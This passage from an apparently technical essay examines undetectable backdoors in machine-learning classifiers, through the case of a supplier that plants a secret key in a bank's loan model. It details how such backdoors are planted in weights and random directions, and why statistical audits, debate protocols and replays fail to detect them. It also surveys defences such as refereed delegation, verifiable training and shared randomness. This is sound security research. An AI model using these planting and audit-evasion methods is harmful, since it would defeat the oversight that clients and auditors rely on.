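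Collins and colleagues ran six tests for signs of tampering. Three checked whether the numbers in the random directions followed a bell curve and whether the matrix as a whole had any unusually strong direction. The other three compared backdoored and clean classifiers on fresh inputs, looking at the distribution of scores, the share of positive answers and the spread of confidence. None found a significant difference at the 5% level, before or after the change of tolerance. They also varied the sizes, up to inputs of 128 numbers with a key that changed 40 of them, and again found no significant difference.

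This is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because general-purpose tests would be expected to miss a pattern that appears only along one secret direction. To check that the tests were not too weak, Collins and colleagues ran them on pairs of clean classifiers and again found no differences. That shows the tests don't raise false alarms, but it can't show that they would catch a real backdoor. Collins and colleagues do not claim that lattice problems are hard at these sizes, and they did not try an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier replies. They did show that planting the backdoor takes only ordinary scientific programming, with no special tools.

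The paper also mentions a risk to the planter that the theorem does not cover. Snoogle adds the same key to every application it alters, so a bank that keeps records of its applications might notice the same offset in unrelated ones.

### Deeper networks

Both 2022 constructions have a single hidden layer of random weights, while modern image classifiers have many trained layers. Two papers from May 2026 try to bridge that gap, one with a proof and one with a conjecture.

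The attack in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* starts from a finished image classifier, whose early layers turn a picture into a list of numbers and whose last few layers turn that list into an answer. The planter picks a secret direction for the list and computes a faint pattern that, when added to any picture, pushes its list in that direction. The pattern changes no pixel by more than 24 brightness levels out of 255. The planter then adds multiples of the secret direction to some of the weights in the first of those last few layers, and does the same with a new secret direction in each layer after it. The push travels through these layers and favours whichever class the planter chose. The planter also adds random noise to the same weights to hide the changes.

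The proof shows that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient auditor can reliably tell this network from a copy of the original with only the noise added. The paper defends using this noisy copy for the comparison, rather than the original network, on the grounds that the noise changes almost none of the answers if the original decides by a clear enough margin. The noisy copy then has no backdoor, so any detector that flags it is mistaken. Eggen and colleagues object that such noisy weights do not arise naturally.

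Both points can be right because they concern different claims. The proof protects the planter from an auditor who claims that the network contains a backdoor, but not from one who claims only that somebody altered the weights. The alteration could be easy to show if the original network is public.

The experiments covered three kinds of network and three sets of images. On small photographs in ten classes, the trigger produced the planter's chosen answer between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time. On traffic signs it succeeded between 60.8% and 75.0% of the time, with large differences from run to run. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, although one reached 0.50 in two of the nine combinations of network and image set.

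Accuracy may be a better test than any of the three. Backdooring one network that recognised digits in photographs cut its accuracy from 94.3% to 85.2%, while its noisy copy stayed at 94.3%. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect would have good reason to be suspicious. The drop doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the limit as layers grow wider and gives no figure for layers of any particular size. The transformer networks lost less than 1.5 percentage points, so the test would not work on every network.

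Retraining the last layers on a few hundred clean pictures gave equally mixed results. After 20 passes, the trigger's success rate on the same digit network dropped from 80.4% to 3.1%. On the ten-class photographs, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time in two of the three networks.

Eggen and colleagues argue that the planter can use a direction the network already has instead of introducing a foreign one. A network that can tell cats from dogs must already have an internal direction that separates them. To find such a direction, they fit a straight boundary between the network's internal responses to two classes. They then keep only the direction's largest components and stretch the weights of one late layer along it. Adding a computed pattern to a picture of the first class then pushes the picture across the boundary into the second.

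They tested this on a convolutional network and a transformer, with everyday photographs and biomedical images. They tried five existing defences, including pruning inactive weights and adding noise, and none removed the backdoor without making the network useless. They do not prove that the backdoor is undetectable. To detect it, an auditor would have to distinguish between two distributions of trained weights that nobody can write down, which they conjecture is intractable in practice.

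Their direction is also easier for an auditor to guess than a random one. An auditor with some sample pictures could fit the same kind of boundary for every pair of classes, and ten classes make only 45 pairs. The conjecture therefore has to hold even for an auditor who looks in roughly the right place, so the stretched weights would have to resemble those that ordinary training produces.

### When unlimited computing power does not help

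An auditor with unlimited time could find the Fourier-feature key by trying every possibility, and the key would prove tampering. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues showed that even an unlimited search would not prove tampering in a class of deep networks planted with their reversed kind of key, which gives two distant inputs nearly the same output.

The networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed matrix of random bell-curve numbers that compresses n input numbers into m.
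- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so they neither merge points that are far apart nor tear apart points that are close. This means they can't compress any further.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

Because the later layers preserve distances, two inputs can get nearly the same output only if the first layer brings them close together. Standard assumptions about lattices imply that no efficient algorithm can find inputs that the first layer brings very close.

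The planter picks a key z with n entries, each +1 or −1. For each row of the matrix, it draws an ordinary random row and subtracts a small multiple of z, chosen so that the row's inner product with z is almost zero. If n is 10,000, that product would normally be around 100 in size without this change, so the planter has to move each entry by only about 0.01, while the entries are typically around 1 in size. Adding z to any input then leaves the first layer's output almost unchanged, so the later layers receive almost the same input as before.

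Bogdanov and colleagues use the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks to measure how well the backdoor is hidden. This distance is the largest advantage any test can have, however much computation it uses. They prove it is about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. If we ignore that factor and constants, the distance is 0.1 when n = 10,000 and m = 100. An auditor with that advantage, shown honest and backdoored networks equally often, is right 55% of the time.

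The auditor can come close to this limit just by adding up the squares of the matrix's entries. The total averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix of this size and about 100 less for a backdoored one, because the planter has removed almost all of each row's component along z. But the total for honest matrices typically varies by about 1,400, so the test has an advantage of only about 0.03. That is still too large to be negligible in the cryptographic sense, and it shrinks only as the first layer compresses more.

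Unlimited computing power helps an auditor so little because honest matrices have keys too. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of +1s and −1s, and when n is much larger than m, some of them make every row nearly cancel out by chance. An auditor who tried them all would find the planter's key among many natural ones and could not tell which was planted.

The success of an accusation against Snoogle therefore depends on exactly what the accuser claims. An opponent with unlimited computing power who claims that Snoogle tampered with the network can do little better than guess. If it instead claims that the network gives nearly the same output for two very different inputs, it can search until it finds such a pair, but Snoogle can truthfully reply that an honest network would have such pairs too.

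The most important claim for the bank may be that only Snoogle can produce such pairs at will. That depends on what Snoogle knows, and the weights contain almost no evidence of this.

### How much power the key gives

Bogdanov and colleagues also ask how much a key is worth to its holder. They define the strength of a backdoor by comparing the closest pair of outputs that any efficient outsider can produce with the gap that the key guarantees. If the ratio of the outsider's gap to the planter's is above one, the key gives its holder power that nobody else has. For their networks, the strength is at least about

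2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is about 10²⁷ divided by β, again ignoring constants.

In small experiments by Bogdanov and colleagues, the gap between the planted key and the best key that search algorithms could find was larger than the theory predicts. With 100 inputs and a first layer that compressed them to ten numbers, adding the planted key moved that layer's output by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The best key found by any of three search algorithms moved it by 0.03. However, an honest matrix of that size would almost certainly have no key as good as the planted one, so an auditor with unlimited time could find the planted key and prove tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient auditor could do this, but they have not proved it.

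Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and similar items should get similar lists. A simple classifier that used these lists identified the type of clothing about 89% of the time. They then added a scaled-up copy of the key to a picture of an ankle boot, which visibly changed the picture. The altered picture's list was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's list was. With suitable settings, it can be closer by several orders of magnitude.

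The example shows that the backdoor works in a trained network, but it is weak evidence of how well the backdoor is hidden. The first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is about 0.57, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee much. Bogdanov and colleagues left the actual statistical distance for later work.

The Fourier-feature backdoor has a strength below one because outsiders can find stronger adversarial examples without the key, as Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues. Goldwasser and colleagues had presented the small change made by the key as an advantage. The key moves an application with 10,000 numbers by 20, while they estimated that naturally occurring adversarial examples need a change of around √10,000, or 100. Outsiders can apparently fool these classifiers with a smaller change than that estimate suggests.

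So Snoogle could plant this backdoor and end up with less power over the bank's classifier than a competent stranger has. The stranger's adversarial examples are also not evidence that Snoogle tampered with the classifier, because the search that found them must work about equally well on one that Snoogle trained honestly. Anyone can check whether a search has found two nearby applications with opposite answers, so an efficient search that succeeded noticeably more often on tampered classifiers than on honest ones could be used to detect tampering, which the hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors rules out.

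## Putting the tampered classifier on trial

A debate about Snoogle's classifier faces the same obstacle as that search for adversarial examples. If the debaters and the judge are efficient, the whole debate is an efficient procedure that takes a classifier and returns a verdict. No efficient procedure can tell a classifier with an undetectable backdoor from a clean one.

### An efficient debate is an efficient audit

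Suppose the bank and Snoogle debate the claim that Snoogle trained the classifier cleanly. A defender argues for the claim, an honest opponent argues against it, and a judge accepts or rejects it. All three are efficient and see only public information, which may include the weights, the training data and the random numbers that Snoogle has disclosed.

Two numbers, a and b, measure how well the debate works. The judge accepts a clean classifier with probability 1 − a if the defender follows the prescribed strategy. If the classifier has a backdoor, the honest opponent keeps the probability of acceptance at or below b, whatever the defender does.

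An auditor can turn this debate into a test. It takes a classifier of unknown origin and runs the defender's prescribed strategy, the honest opponent's strategy and the judge's rule on its own computer, passing the messages between them. It flags the classifier if the judge rejects. The auditor then flags a clean classifier with probability a. It flags a backdoored one with probability at least 1 − b, because the bound b holds against every defender, including one who follows the prescribed strategy. Its advantage is therefore

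Pr[auditor flags a backdoored model] − Pr[auditor flags a clean model] ≥ (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

The auditor is efficient because its running time is about the sum of three polynomial running times. If the backdoor is undetectable, 1 − a − b must be negligible, so the judge accepts backdoored classifiers at least as often as clean ones, up to a negligible difference. This follows from the definitions of completeness, soundness and undetectability, without further assumptions about the debate.

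To achieve this, Snoogle only has to ignore the key and defend the backdoored classifier exactly as an honest company would defend a clean one.

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of clean classifiers, so a is 0.05. Then b is at least 0.95, less a negligible amount. Out of 1,000 clean classifiers and 1,000 backdoored ones, the judge would accept about 950 of each. If a bank thought before the debate that one classifier in ten had a backdoor, it should still think so afterwards, whatever the verdict. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rare only when true claims win more often than false ones, and here they win equally often.

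The backdoor has to be undetectable to someone with the same access as the debaters. If the debaters can only submit queries, the plain signature backdoor is hidden well enough. If they can read the weights, the argument applies to the Fourier-feature backdoor and the obfuscated networks, but not to the plain signature backdoor, because an opponent might find it.

A human judge complicates the argument a little, because the auditor can't simulate a person. It would have to show the person the simulated debate and ask for a verdict. The argument must then assume that the backdoor stays hidden even from efficient algorithms that can consult a person. That seems a mild extra assumption, since no one expects human intuition to help an algorithm find short vectors in lattices.

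The argument also applies to some claims about behavior. Goldwasser and colleagues consider an ideal training method that always produces classifiers without adversarial examples. An undetectable backdoor for that method would give every input an adversarial example, so an efficient debate couldn't certify that a classifier has none.

### Merging the opponent with the judge

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) use a closely related reduction to study a different question, whether someone can check an AI system's conclusion without learning the confidential data behind it. In one example, an employer wants to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, but the employee doesn't want to hand over medical records. The prover, which defends the conclusion, has the records, but the opponent and the judge don't. Checking the conclusion also requires a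 physician's opinion, which the paper models as an oracle, a function that everyone can query but nobody can look inside.

The reduction replaces the opponent and the judge with a single verifier, which runs the honest opponent's program to exchange messages with the prover, then runs the judge's program to reach a verdict. The verifier is as sound as the original debate, because soundness in a debate already assumes an honest opponent. It is also complete, because the prover of a true claim must be able to win against any opponent, including an honest one. Its running time is proportional to the opponent's and the judge's combined. It learns exactly what those two would have learned together, so the merged version keeps the data private if the debate did.

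Chiesa and colleagues had already proved that a single prover can't always keep its data private, and the reduction extends this result to debate. In their proof, the prover claims that a table of random bits, with 2ᵐ rows and m columns, has a row containing only zeros. The prover's secret is the label of that row. A cheating prover can pick a row at random, pretend that its bits are all zero, and otherwise run the honest prover's program. The verifier can't tell the two provers apart unless it looks at that row, so a sound verifier must look at it, which requires knowing its label. Adding a second debater doesn't make privacy possible here, although it can greatly reduce the verifier's work in other settings.

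The cheat in this proof resembles Snoogle, since both run the honest program on something they have doctored. But Chiesa and colleagues make no claim about backdoors, and their reduction is not quite an audit because it leaves the prover outside the merged verifier. They keep the prover separate because it has confidential data that the verifier lacks. When the honest defender of a classifier has no private information, the auditor can run the defender's side too, and so can use the whole debate as a test without anyone else's help.

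The smaller merger is still informative when the defender does have private information. The bank can't stage the whole debate alone, but it can run the honest opponent's program itself and question Snoogle directly, with the same chance of catching it. The opponent may save the bank a great deal of computing, but it doesn't catch anything the bank would miss if it did that computing itself.

Both mergers require an efficient honest opponent. Chiesa and colleagues point out that theirs does not cover debates in which the honest opponent needs more than polynomial time.

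### More rounds and better questions

A longer debate doesn't help. If it has a thousand rounds and each of the three parties takes a million steps per round, the auditor has to run three billion steps, which takes a computer seconds. Only a debate with more than polynomially many rounds would be too long for the auditor to simulate, and it would be too long for any judge as well. The argument doesn't apply to the PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues, but only because an efficient auditor couldn't simulate the theorem's computationally unlimited debaters.

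Cleverer questions don't help either. The opponent chooses each question using only public information, earlier answers and coin tosses, so the auditor can generate the same questions and answer them as an honest defender would. Suppose the opponent asks how Snoogle drew the 417th random direction, and whether it knows a small vector that reverses nearly every feature. An honest company would say that it drew the direction from a bell curve and knows of no such vector, and Snoogle says the same. If some question made these replies look noticeably worse for backdoored classifiers than for clean ones, the auditor could use it to detect the backdoor.

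The opponent might instead question several isolated copies of Snoogle's debater. This works well against people who invent details and contradict each other, but Snoogle's copies don't need to invent anything. They all follow the honest script and share any coin tosses that honest copies would share. The auditor can run ten copies as easily as one, if it keeps their messages separate.

All these techniques might catch a careless planter. A debater that improvises, or lets the key influence its answers, could do worse than one that sticks to the honest script. Questioning would also work if Snoogle's debater were an AI system that knew the key and couldn't lie about it, but then the bank could ask it about the key directly and wouldn't need a debate.

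### Evidence that a planter cannot fake

The auditor can run the defender's side only if an honest defender has no information the auditor lacks. A real company would know more, since it has training logs, notes and perhaps a record of how it generated its random numbers.

Private records help only if a planter can't fake them convincingly. Suppose Snoogle can efficiently produce a backdoored classifier with false records, and no efficient test can distinguish this pair from a clean classifier with genuine records. The argument then applies to the pair, and the judge again accepts backdoored and clean pairs equally often. With the Fourier-feature backdoor, disclosed random numbers and training logs both fail in this way, even though the logs can be genuine.

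Useful evidence would have to show where the random numbers came from, for instance that Snoogle took them from a public source it didn't control. Chiesa and colleagues describe a general tool for this, the signed oracle. A trusted party digitally signs each of the oracle's answers, so anyone can check an answer later without asking for it again. Assuming a standard type of hash function exists, a single prover can then convince a fast verifier of the result of any computation that uses the oracle, without revealing its confidential data or needing an honest opponent.

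For the bank, the trusted party could be a service that issues random numbers and signs them. Snoogle could show a valid signature on its directions only if the service had issued them, because Snoogle can't forge the service's signature. Tampered directions would therefore have no valid signature. The bank could check the signature itself, without a debate, but it would have to trust the service to sign only genuinely random numbers and to guard its signing key.

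### An opponent who knows the key or saw the tampering

Suppose the opponent is a former Snoogle engineer who kept a copy of the key. The auditor can't run this opponent's side because it doesn't have the key. With the Fourier-feature backdoor, the engineer wins in one message. The judge adds the key to twenty refused applications and sees the classifier approve nearly all of them, then checks that the key lines up with every random direction in a way that no vector would by chance. With the signature backdoor, the engineer signs an application the judge chooses. The engineer could have exposed either backdoor just as well by writing to the bank, without a debate.

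Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters by having a model argue against a copy of itself. A copy of the model that planted a backdoor would have the key only if it also had the planter's memory of the random numbers drawn during the planting, because the key comes from those numbers. The planter's weights alone would give the copy only the method for planting a backdoor, which is public anyway.

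An opponent that saw the tampering but doesn't know the key has a weaker case. It can testify that Snoogle replaced the random number generator, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about an honest company. A judge who always believed such testimony would reject clean classifiers whenever an opponent lied. The testimony is stronger evidence if it comes with something a liar couldn't produce, such as a log signed by the machine that ran the training.

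### Breaking the cryptography

An opponent who can compute the key doesn't need inside knowledge. Debate was designed for cases like the Fourier-feature backdoor, where a judge who could never have found the key can quickly check it. The networks of Bogdanov and colleagues are an exception because a clean network also has keys, so finding one doesn't show that the network was tampered with.

Small examples may already be breakable. In the main experiment of Collins and colleagues, the key changed ten of an input's 64 numbers, which can be chosen in about 150 billion ways. For each choice, the opponent would only have to look for layers in ten dimensions, where lattice algorithms are fast. If each check took a millisecond, 1,000 processors could check every choice in under two days. But for a key that changes 100 of 10,000 numbers, there are more than 10²⁴¹ choices.

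For keys of that size, the opponent would need a mathematical advance. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both discoveries came from tests of unreleased AI models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

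The announcement probably has no bearing on the lattice problems behind the Fourier-feature backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two such problems is too hard for quantum computers to solve efficiently, even if the answer may be off by a polynomial factor. One is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector, and the other is to find a full set of short vectors pointing in independent directions. An efficient detector for the backdoor would yield efficient quantum algorithms for both problems, which would threaten ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two post-quantum standards based on lattices. If those standards are unaffected, neither company is likely to have such a detector. This inference isn't certain, because such proofs describe what happens as problems grow and guarantee little at any particular size.

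Anthropic had released four papers on lattices on November 30. OpenAI and Anthropic describe them as unrelated to the December findings, but they are more relevant to the backdoor. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic says the method is still dramatically slower than existing ones at the key sizes people use. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the 2022 backdoor paper, told NPR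 that the attack was "very, very theoretical".

The Fourier-feature backdoor depends on arbitrary lattices, which need not have any such symmetry. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers reviewed the work, and MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* also covers their findings. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the panel noted that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen the theory behind those systems. So the November papers give a planter slightly more reason to trust this backdoor. Even a quasi-polynomial attack on arbitrary lattices could matter a great deal to a bank in practice, but it wouldn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees safety only against polynomial-time auditors.

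The December findings could matter more for the signature backdoor, if Snoogle chose one of the affected schemes. The 512-bit signature hidden in the payslip is of a type that often uses an elliptic curve called P-256. Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, according to thezvi's timeline, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether their findings affect it. An opponent who could forge such signatures, and who had found the verification key in the weights, could make a working trigger for Snoogle's classifier. Snoogle could protect itself by switching to ML-DSA, whose shortest signatures take 19,360 bits and would still fit easily into a scanned page with a million pixels.

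Once a method of attack is public, the auditor can use it as well as the opponent can, so the debate again adds nothing. But while the two companies keep their methods secret, an opponent run by either of them might break a backdoor that the bank's auditor can't. The bank would then benefit from the opponent's secret mathematics, much as it would from the engineer's copy of the key.

### One application at a time

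Whether the bank should approve a particular application depends on the customer's finances, not on how Snoogle trained the classifier. Being unable to detect a backdoor therefore doesn't limit how well a debate can settle that question. The judge can overrule the classifier without learning whether it has a backdoor.

Whether the application is a trigger is a harder question. An efficient debate about it would again be an efficient test, this time of a classifier and an application together, so it too would fail on the obfuscated functions in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

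The bank would have little use for a classifier if it debated every application, but it could debate a random sample. Suppose Snoogle sells 200 triggered applications and the bank debates a random 1% of its approvals. The chance that at least one of the 200 is debated is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A wrong approval wouldn't prove tampering, but it would give the bank an application made with the key, which nobody who examined only the finished model could have had. If the classifier had the Fourier-feature backdoor and the customer had earlier submitted the same application without the change, the bank could recover the key from the pair. Sampling would not expose a backdoor that Snoogle had not yet used.

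### When neither side can show anything

The rules could make the defender lose unless it shows that the classifier is clean. The argument would still apply, because the judge's error rates, a and b, must add up to at least one, less a negligible amount, so they can't both be small. If the judge accepts just 5% of backdoored classifiers, it can accept only about 5% of clean ones. If the rules instead require the opponent to prove tampering, the judge accepts nearly all classifiers, backdoored or clean.

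The better choice depends on the stakes and on how common backdoors are. Suppose a clean classifier earns the bank $1 million and a backdoored one costs it $50 million. If 1% of classifiers have backdoors, accepting one earns $490,000 on average, so the bank should accept them all. If 3% have backdoors, accepting one loses $530,000 on average, so the bank should refuse them all. The bank could make either decision without holding a debate.

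Putting the burden of proof on the defender may still help, because a company that expects to lose without evidence has a reason to create some while it trains the classifier. It could, for instance, take its random numbers from a source that everyone can check. If honest companies do this and companies that plant backdoors can't, the judge can start accepting clean classifiers without also accepting backdoored ones.

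## A disputed training run

An honest company can create evidence while it trains a classifier, such as publicly checkable random numbers and a record of the whole run detailed enough for someone else to repeat it. If the bank has specified the program, the data and the random numbers, only one set of weights is correct. Weights with an undetectable backdoor look like something honest training might have produced, but they are wrong if they differ from that set.

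An honest opponent can notice that without a key by running the same program on the same data and comparing the results. If they differ, the two companies will accuse each other, and the bank can't afford to repeat the run, which is why it hired Snoogle.

### Finding the step in dispute

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) showed how a client with a weak computer can settle such a dispute. In their method, refereed delegation, the client gives the same program to two or more servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one is honest, even if the client doesn't know which. The servers use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The method assumes that finding two files with the same fingerprint would take an infeasible amount of computation.

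Suppose the program has a million steps, and its state after each step is everything in memory at that point. Snoogle and the opponent agree on the starting state but disagree on the final one. The referee, who may be the client, asks both for the fingerprint of the state after step 500,000, and the two match. The referee then asks about step 750,000 and gets different fingerprints, then about step 625,000 and gets matching ones. These three rounds narrow the dispute from a million steps to 125,000. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, 20 rounds narrow it to one. The two sides might then agree on the state after step 700,000 but disagree on the state after step 700,001. The referee carries out that one step and sees who is wrong.

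To do this, the referee needs only the few numbers in memory that the step uses and a proof that they belong to the agreed state. The servers can provide this proof because they compute a state's fingerprint from the fingerprints of its parts, arranged in a tree. For a memory with a billion entries, each proof takes about 30 fingerprints.

Whatever Snoogle answers, the search ends at a step where both sides accept the starting state but report different results. The honest opponent reports only true states, so the accepted starting state and the opponent's result are both true, and Snoogle's result is false. If Snoogle's states differ from the true ones, match them again and later differ once more, that only affects which of its false steps the referee checks.

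The halving resembles the one in the debate about counting primes, but there Bob needed true counts that he could not realistically compute. Here the opponent gets the true states by running the program once and keeping records, so a real system could follow the honest strategy.

Canetti and colleagues built a working version for Windows programs. Their fuller account, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a single-round protocol that doesn't depend on a hash function, but the protocol covers only computations that many parallel processors could finish very quickly.

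### Training a network under a referee

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to neural networks. The client specifies the network, its initial weights, the training data and the settings, and at least two trainers carry out the run. Each training step processes a batch of examples and updates the weights, and the state can fill many gigabytes. For a model with eight billion weights, computing one fingerprint took about 15 seconds on the machine they used. Computing one after each of a million steps would take nearly six months.

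The trainers therefore save a limited number of checkpoints, and the referee asks for all of their fingerprints at once instead of repeatedly halving the disputed range. With 100 checkpoints in a million-step run, the first exchange narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps. Both trainers rerun those steps with 100 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 100 steps, and then rerun those to find the single disputed step. This takes three exchanges instead of twenty, and each trainer repeats about 1% of the run. The checkpoints take up a few terabytes of storage for the eight-billion-weight model.

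Even one training step may be too much for the referee to compute, so a second phase divides the step into operators, such as single matrix multiplications. The trainers send fingerprints of each operator's inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first mismatch. If Snoogle changed the label on one loan record, the mismatch appears where the step reads its data, and the referee looks up the record in the bank's file. If Snoogle added a signature check to the network, the referee compares Snoogle's list of operators with the one the bank specified. The referee has to compute an operator only when the trainers agree on the operator and its inputs but report different outputs. Arun and colleagues estimate that this computation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

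The opponent can expose all of these alterations without knowing their purpose, but it has to carry out a full training run. If every trainer is dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong result.

A cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the program correctly could remove the need for the second trainer. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. They cite a figure of about 15 minutes to prove one training step, at which rate a million steps would take 28 years. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs about a finished model's answers, because training is long, often involves randomness and carries its state from step to step.

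### Honest runs that do not match

Refereed delegation assumes that two honest runs give identical results. On real hardware they often don't, because computers round after every operation, so the order of operations matters. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 from that gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different graphics processors divide long sums among their cores in different ways, and a change in one digit changes the whole fingerprint. Two honest trainers could therefore end up in a dispute, and the referee would have to rule that one of them was dishonest.

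Arun and colleagues solve this by forcing every processor to add numbers in the same order. On a large data-centre processor, training a model with one billion weights took 67% longer with this method, so two trainers together would use about 3.3 times as much computation as one ordinary run. On a smaller processor, training took 374% longer. Their software handles only 32-bit arithmetic on a single processor, while companies train large models on many processors.

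The alternative is to tolerate small differences. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, measured how much each operator's output varies across four kinds of processor, and let an opponent challenge only differences larger than that. The dispute again narrows to one operator. The referee can then apply a worst-case limit on rounding errors, which is easy to compute, or ask a committee to apply the measured limit, which was 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models. On one language model, attacks that kept every error within the worst-case limit succeeded up to 2.4% of the time, while attacks that stayed within the measured limit never succeeded. Keeping the necessary records increased the model's response time by 0.3%. These tests covered running finished models, not training them.

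Several of the same researchers then turned to training. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare gradients, which training uses to compute each change to the weights. The supplier first commits to a record of the run, and a committee then replays randomly chosen intervals. This added 14.3% to the computation required. Honest intervals failed the check at most 1.1% of the time, and none of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one by an attacker who knew the check's limit and stayed just within it. But the scheme is designed to catch only deviations that show up in the gradients, and it fails if most of the committee is dishonest.

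Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have the trainer seal a compressed fingerprint of the weights at every step, and they replay some steps as a check. For a model with two billion weights, their system slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. The practical version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and it assumes the trainer can't tamper with that program.

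Neither system needs an opponent, and both cost much less than a second training run because they replay only part of the original. If an auditor replays a random 1% of the steps and Snoogle has altered 300 of them, the auditor has about a 95% chance of replaying at least one altered step. If Snoogle has altered only one, the chance is 1%, and one step is enough to replace all the weights with those of a model Snoogle prepared earlier. Su and colleagues respond by making the supplier pay a deposit large enough that cheating loses money on average. That may deter a supplier who wants to save on computing, but one who expects to sell fraudulent loans may have much more to gain.

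Choosing the steps less randomly is risky too. An earlier scheme, Proof-of-Learning, replays the largest updates first, and *SciCheck* (2026) notes that attackers can fake logs that pass this check with less computation than honest training takes. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses measurements from the run to decide what to replay. An opponent who has repeated the whole run doesn't have to choose, and will find even a single altered step every time. So would an auditor with the same budget, but the bank might find it easier to trust two rivals, only one of whom has to be honest, than one auditor whose work it can't check.

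### When the tampered run replays perfectly

All these systems start from inputs that nobody disputes. Arun and colleagues have the client set the initial weights, Su and colleagues publish the starting model and the randomness along with the task, and Liu and Sharma give the verifier the full initial state. With the Fourier-feature backdoor, Snoogle tampers only with the draw of the random directions, before the first training step. If the bank accepts those directions as part of the starting state, an opponent who repeats the run gets exactly the same classifier as Snoogle. Every fingerprint matches, so the referee has no dispute to settle.

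The same gap exists when a bank pays a company to adapt a published model, the case Su and colleagues had in mind. If the model's publisher planted a backdoor that survives further training, a perfect replay shows only that the company didn't add another.

Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The simplest is for the bank to supply the randomness as part of the input. It could send a short random seed and name a public generator that expands the seed into all the directions. If Snoogle substitutes other directions, the opponent can point to the first one that doesn't match. The bank must let its own staff choose only the seed, because an employee who could choose the directions freely could plant the same backdoor.

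Alternatively, Snoogle could prove that it sampled the numbers honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues don't specify how, but one possibility is to have Snoogle pick a 256-bit seed and expand it with a public hash function. There are about 10⁷⁷ seeds. For an honest classifier of the size in the Python experiment, a given key had about one chance in 10⁸³⁹ of fitting by accident. If the hash function behaves like a random one, almost certainly no seed produces the backdoor, even allowing for every small key that Snoogle might try. Snoogle could still train a classifier with each of a million seeds and keep one that happens to approve a particular customer.

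The third remedy removes that freedom by having several parties generate the randomness together, using a coin-flipping protocol that Manuel Blum introduced in 1981. In a simple version, the bank and Snoogle each choose a random string of bits and send each other the string's fingerprint. Then they reveal the strings and combine them, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ, so that 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If either string is random, so is the result. The fingerprints prevent the party that reveals last from changing its string after seeing the other's. That party could still refuse to reveal its string if it dislikes the result, so the rules should count a refusal as a loss. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having a group of servers generate the randomness. At least one server must be honest, which is the same condition that refereed delegation puts on the trainers.

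### A supplier who designs the method

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that these remedies apply only when the supplier provides computing power alone. Many clients also pay for expertise and let the supplier decide how to train the model. A replay can show that Snoogle followed the specification, but it gives the client little assurance if Snoogle also wrote that specification.

Suppose Snoogle tells the bank that random directions are wasteful, and that its engineers have spent a year finding 1,200 better ones. The directions are now part of the design, so no random choices remain to be made by coin flip. But they could be the tampered directions from the Python experiment, where the backdoored classifier was slightly more accurate than the clean one. The difference was too small to be meaningful, but Snoogle could advertise it as an improvement.

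The bank could ask for the same method with freshly drawn directions and check whether accuracy drops. In this example it wouldn't, so the bank could insist on the fresh directions. The test works less well when the constants matter. A pretrained model consists of billions of constants, and redrawing them at random would make it useless to the bank.

The bank also can't simply demand a fixed procedure in advance. *SciCheck* observes that researchers search for a model's configuration and training procedure, so a system that records where models came from can't require them to settle the procedure first. Snoogle could disclose its search, and an opponent could replay that too. But Snoogle also decided what to search for and when to stop. The opponent would have to argue that one of those decisions had no innocent explanation, and no single step in the record would settle whether it had one.

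### What a second party buys

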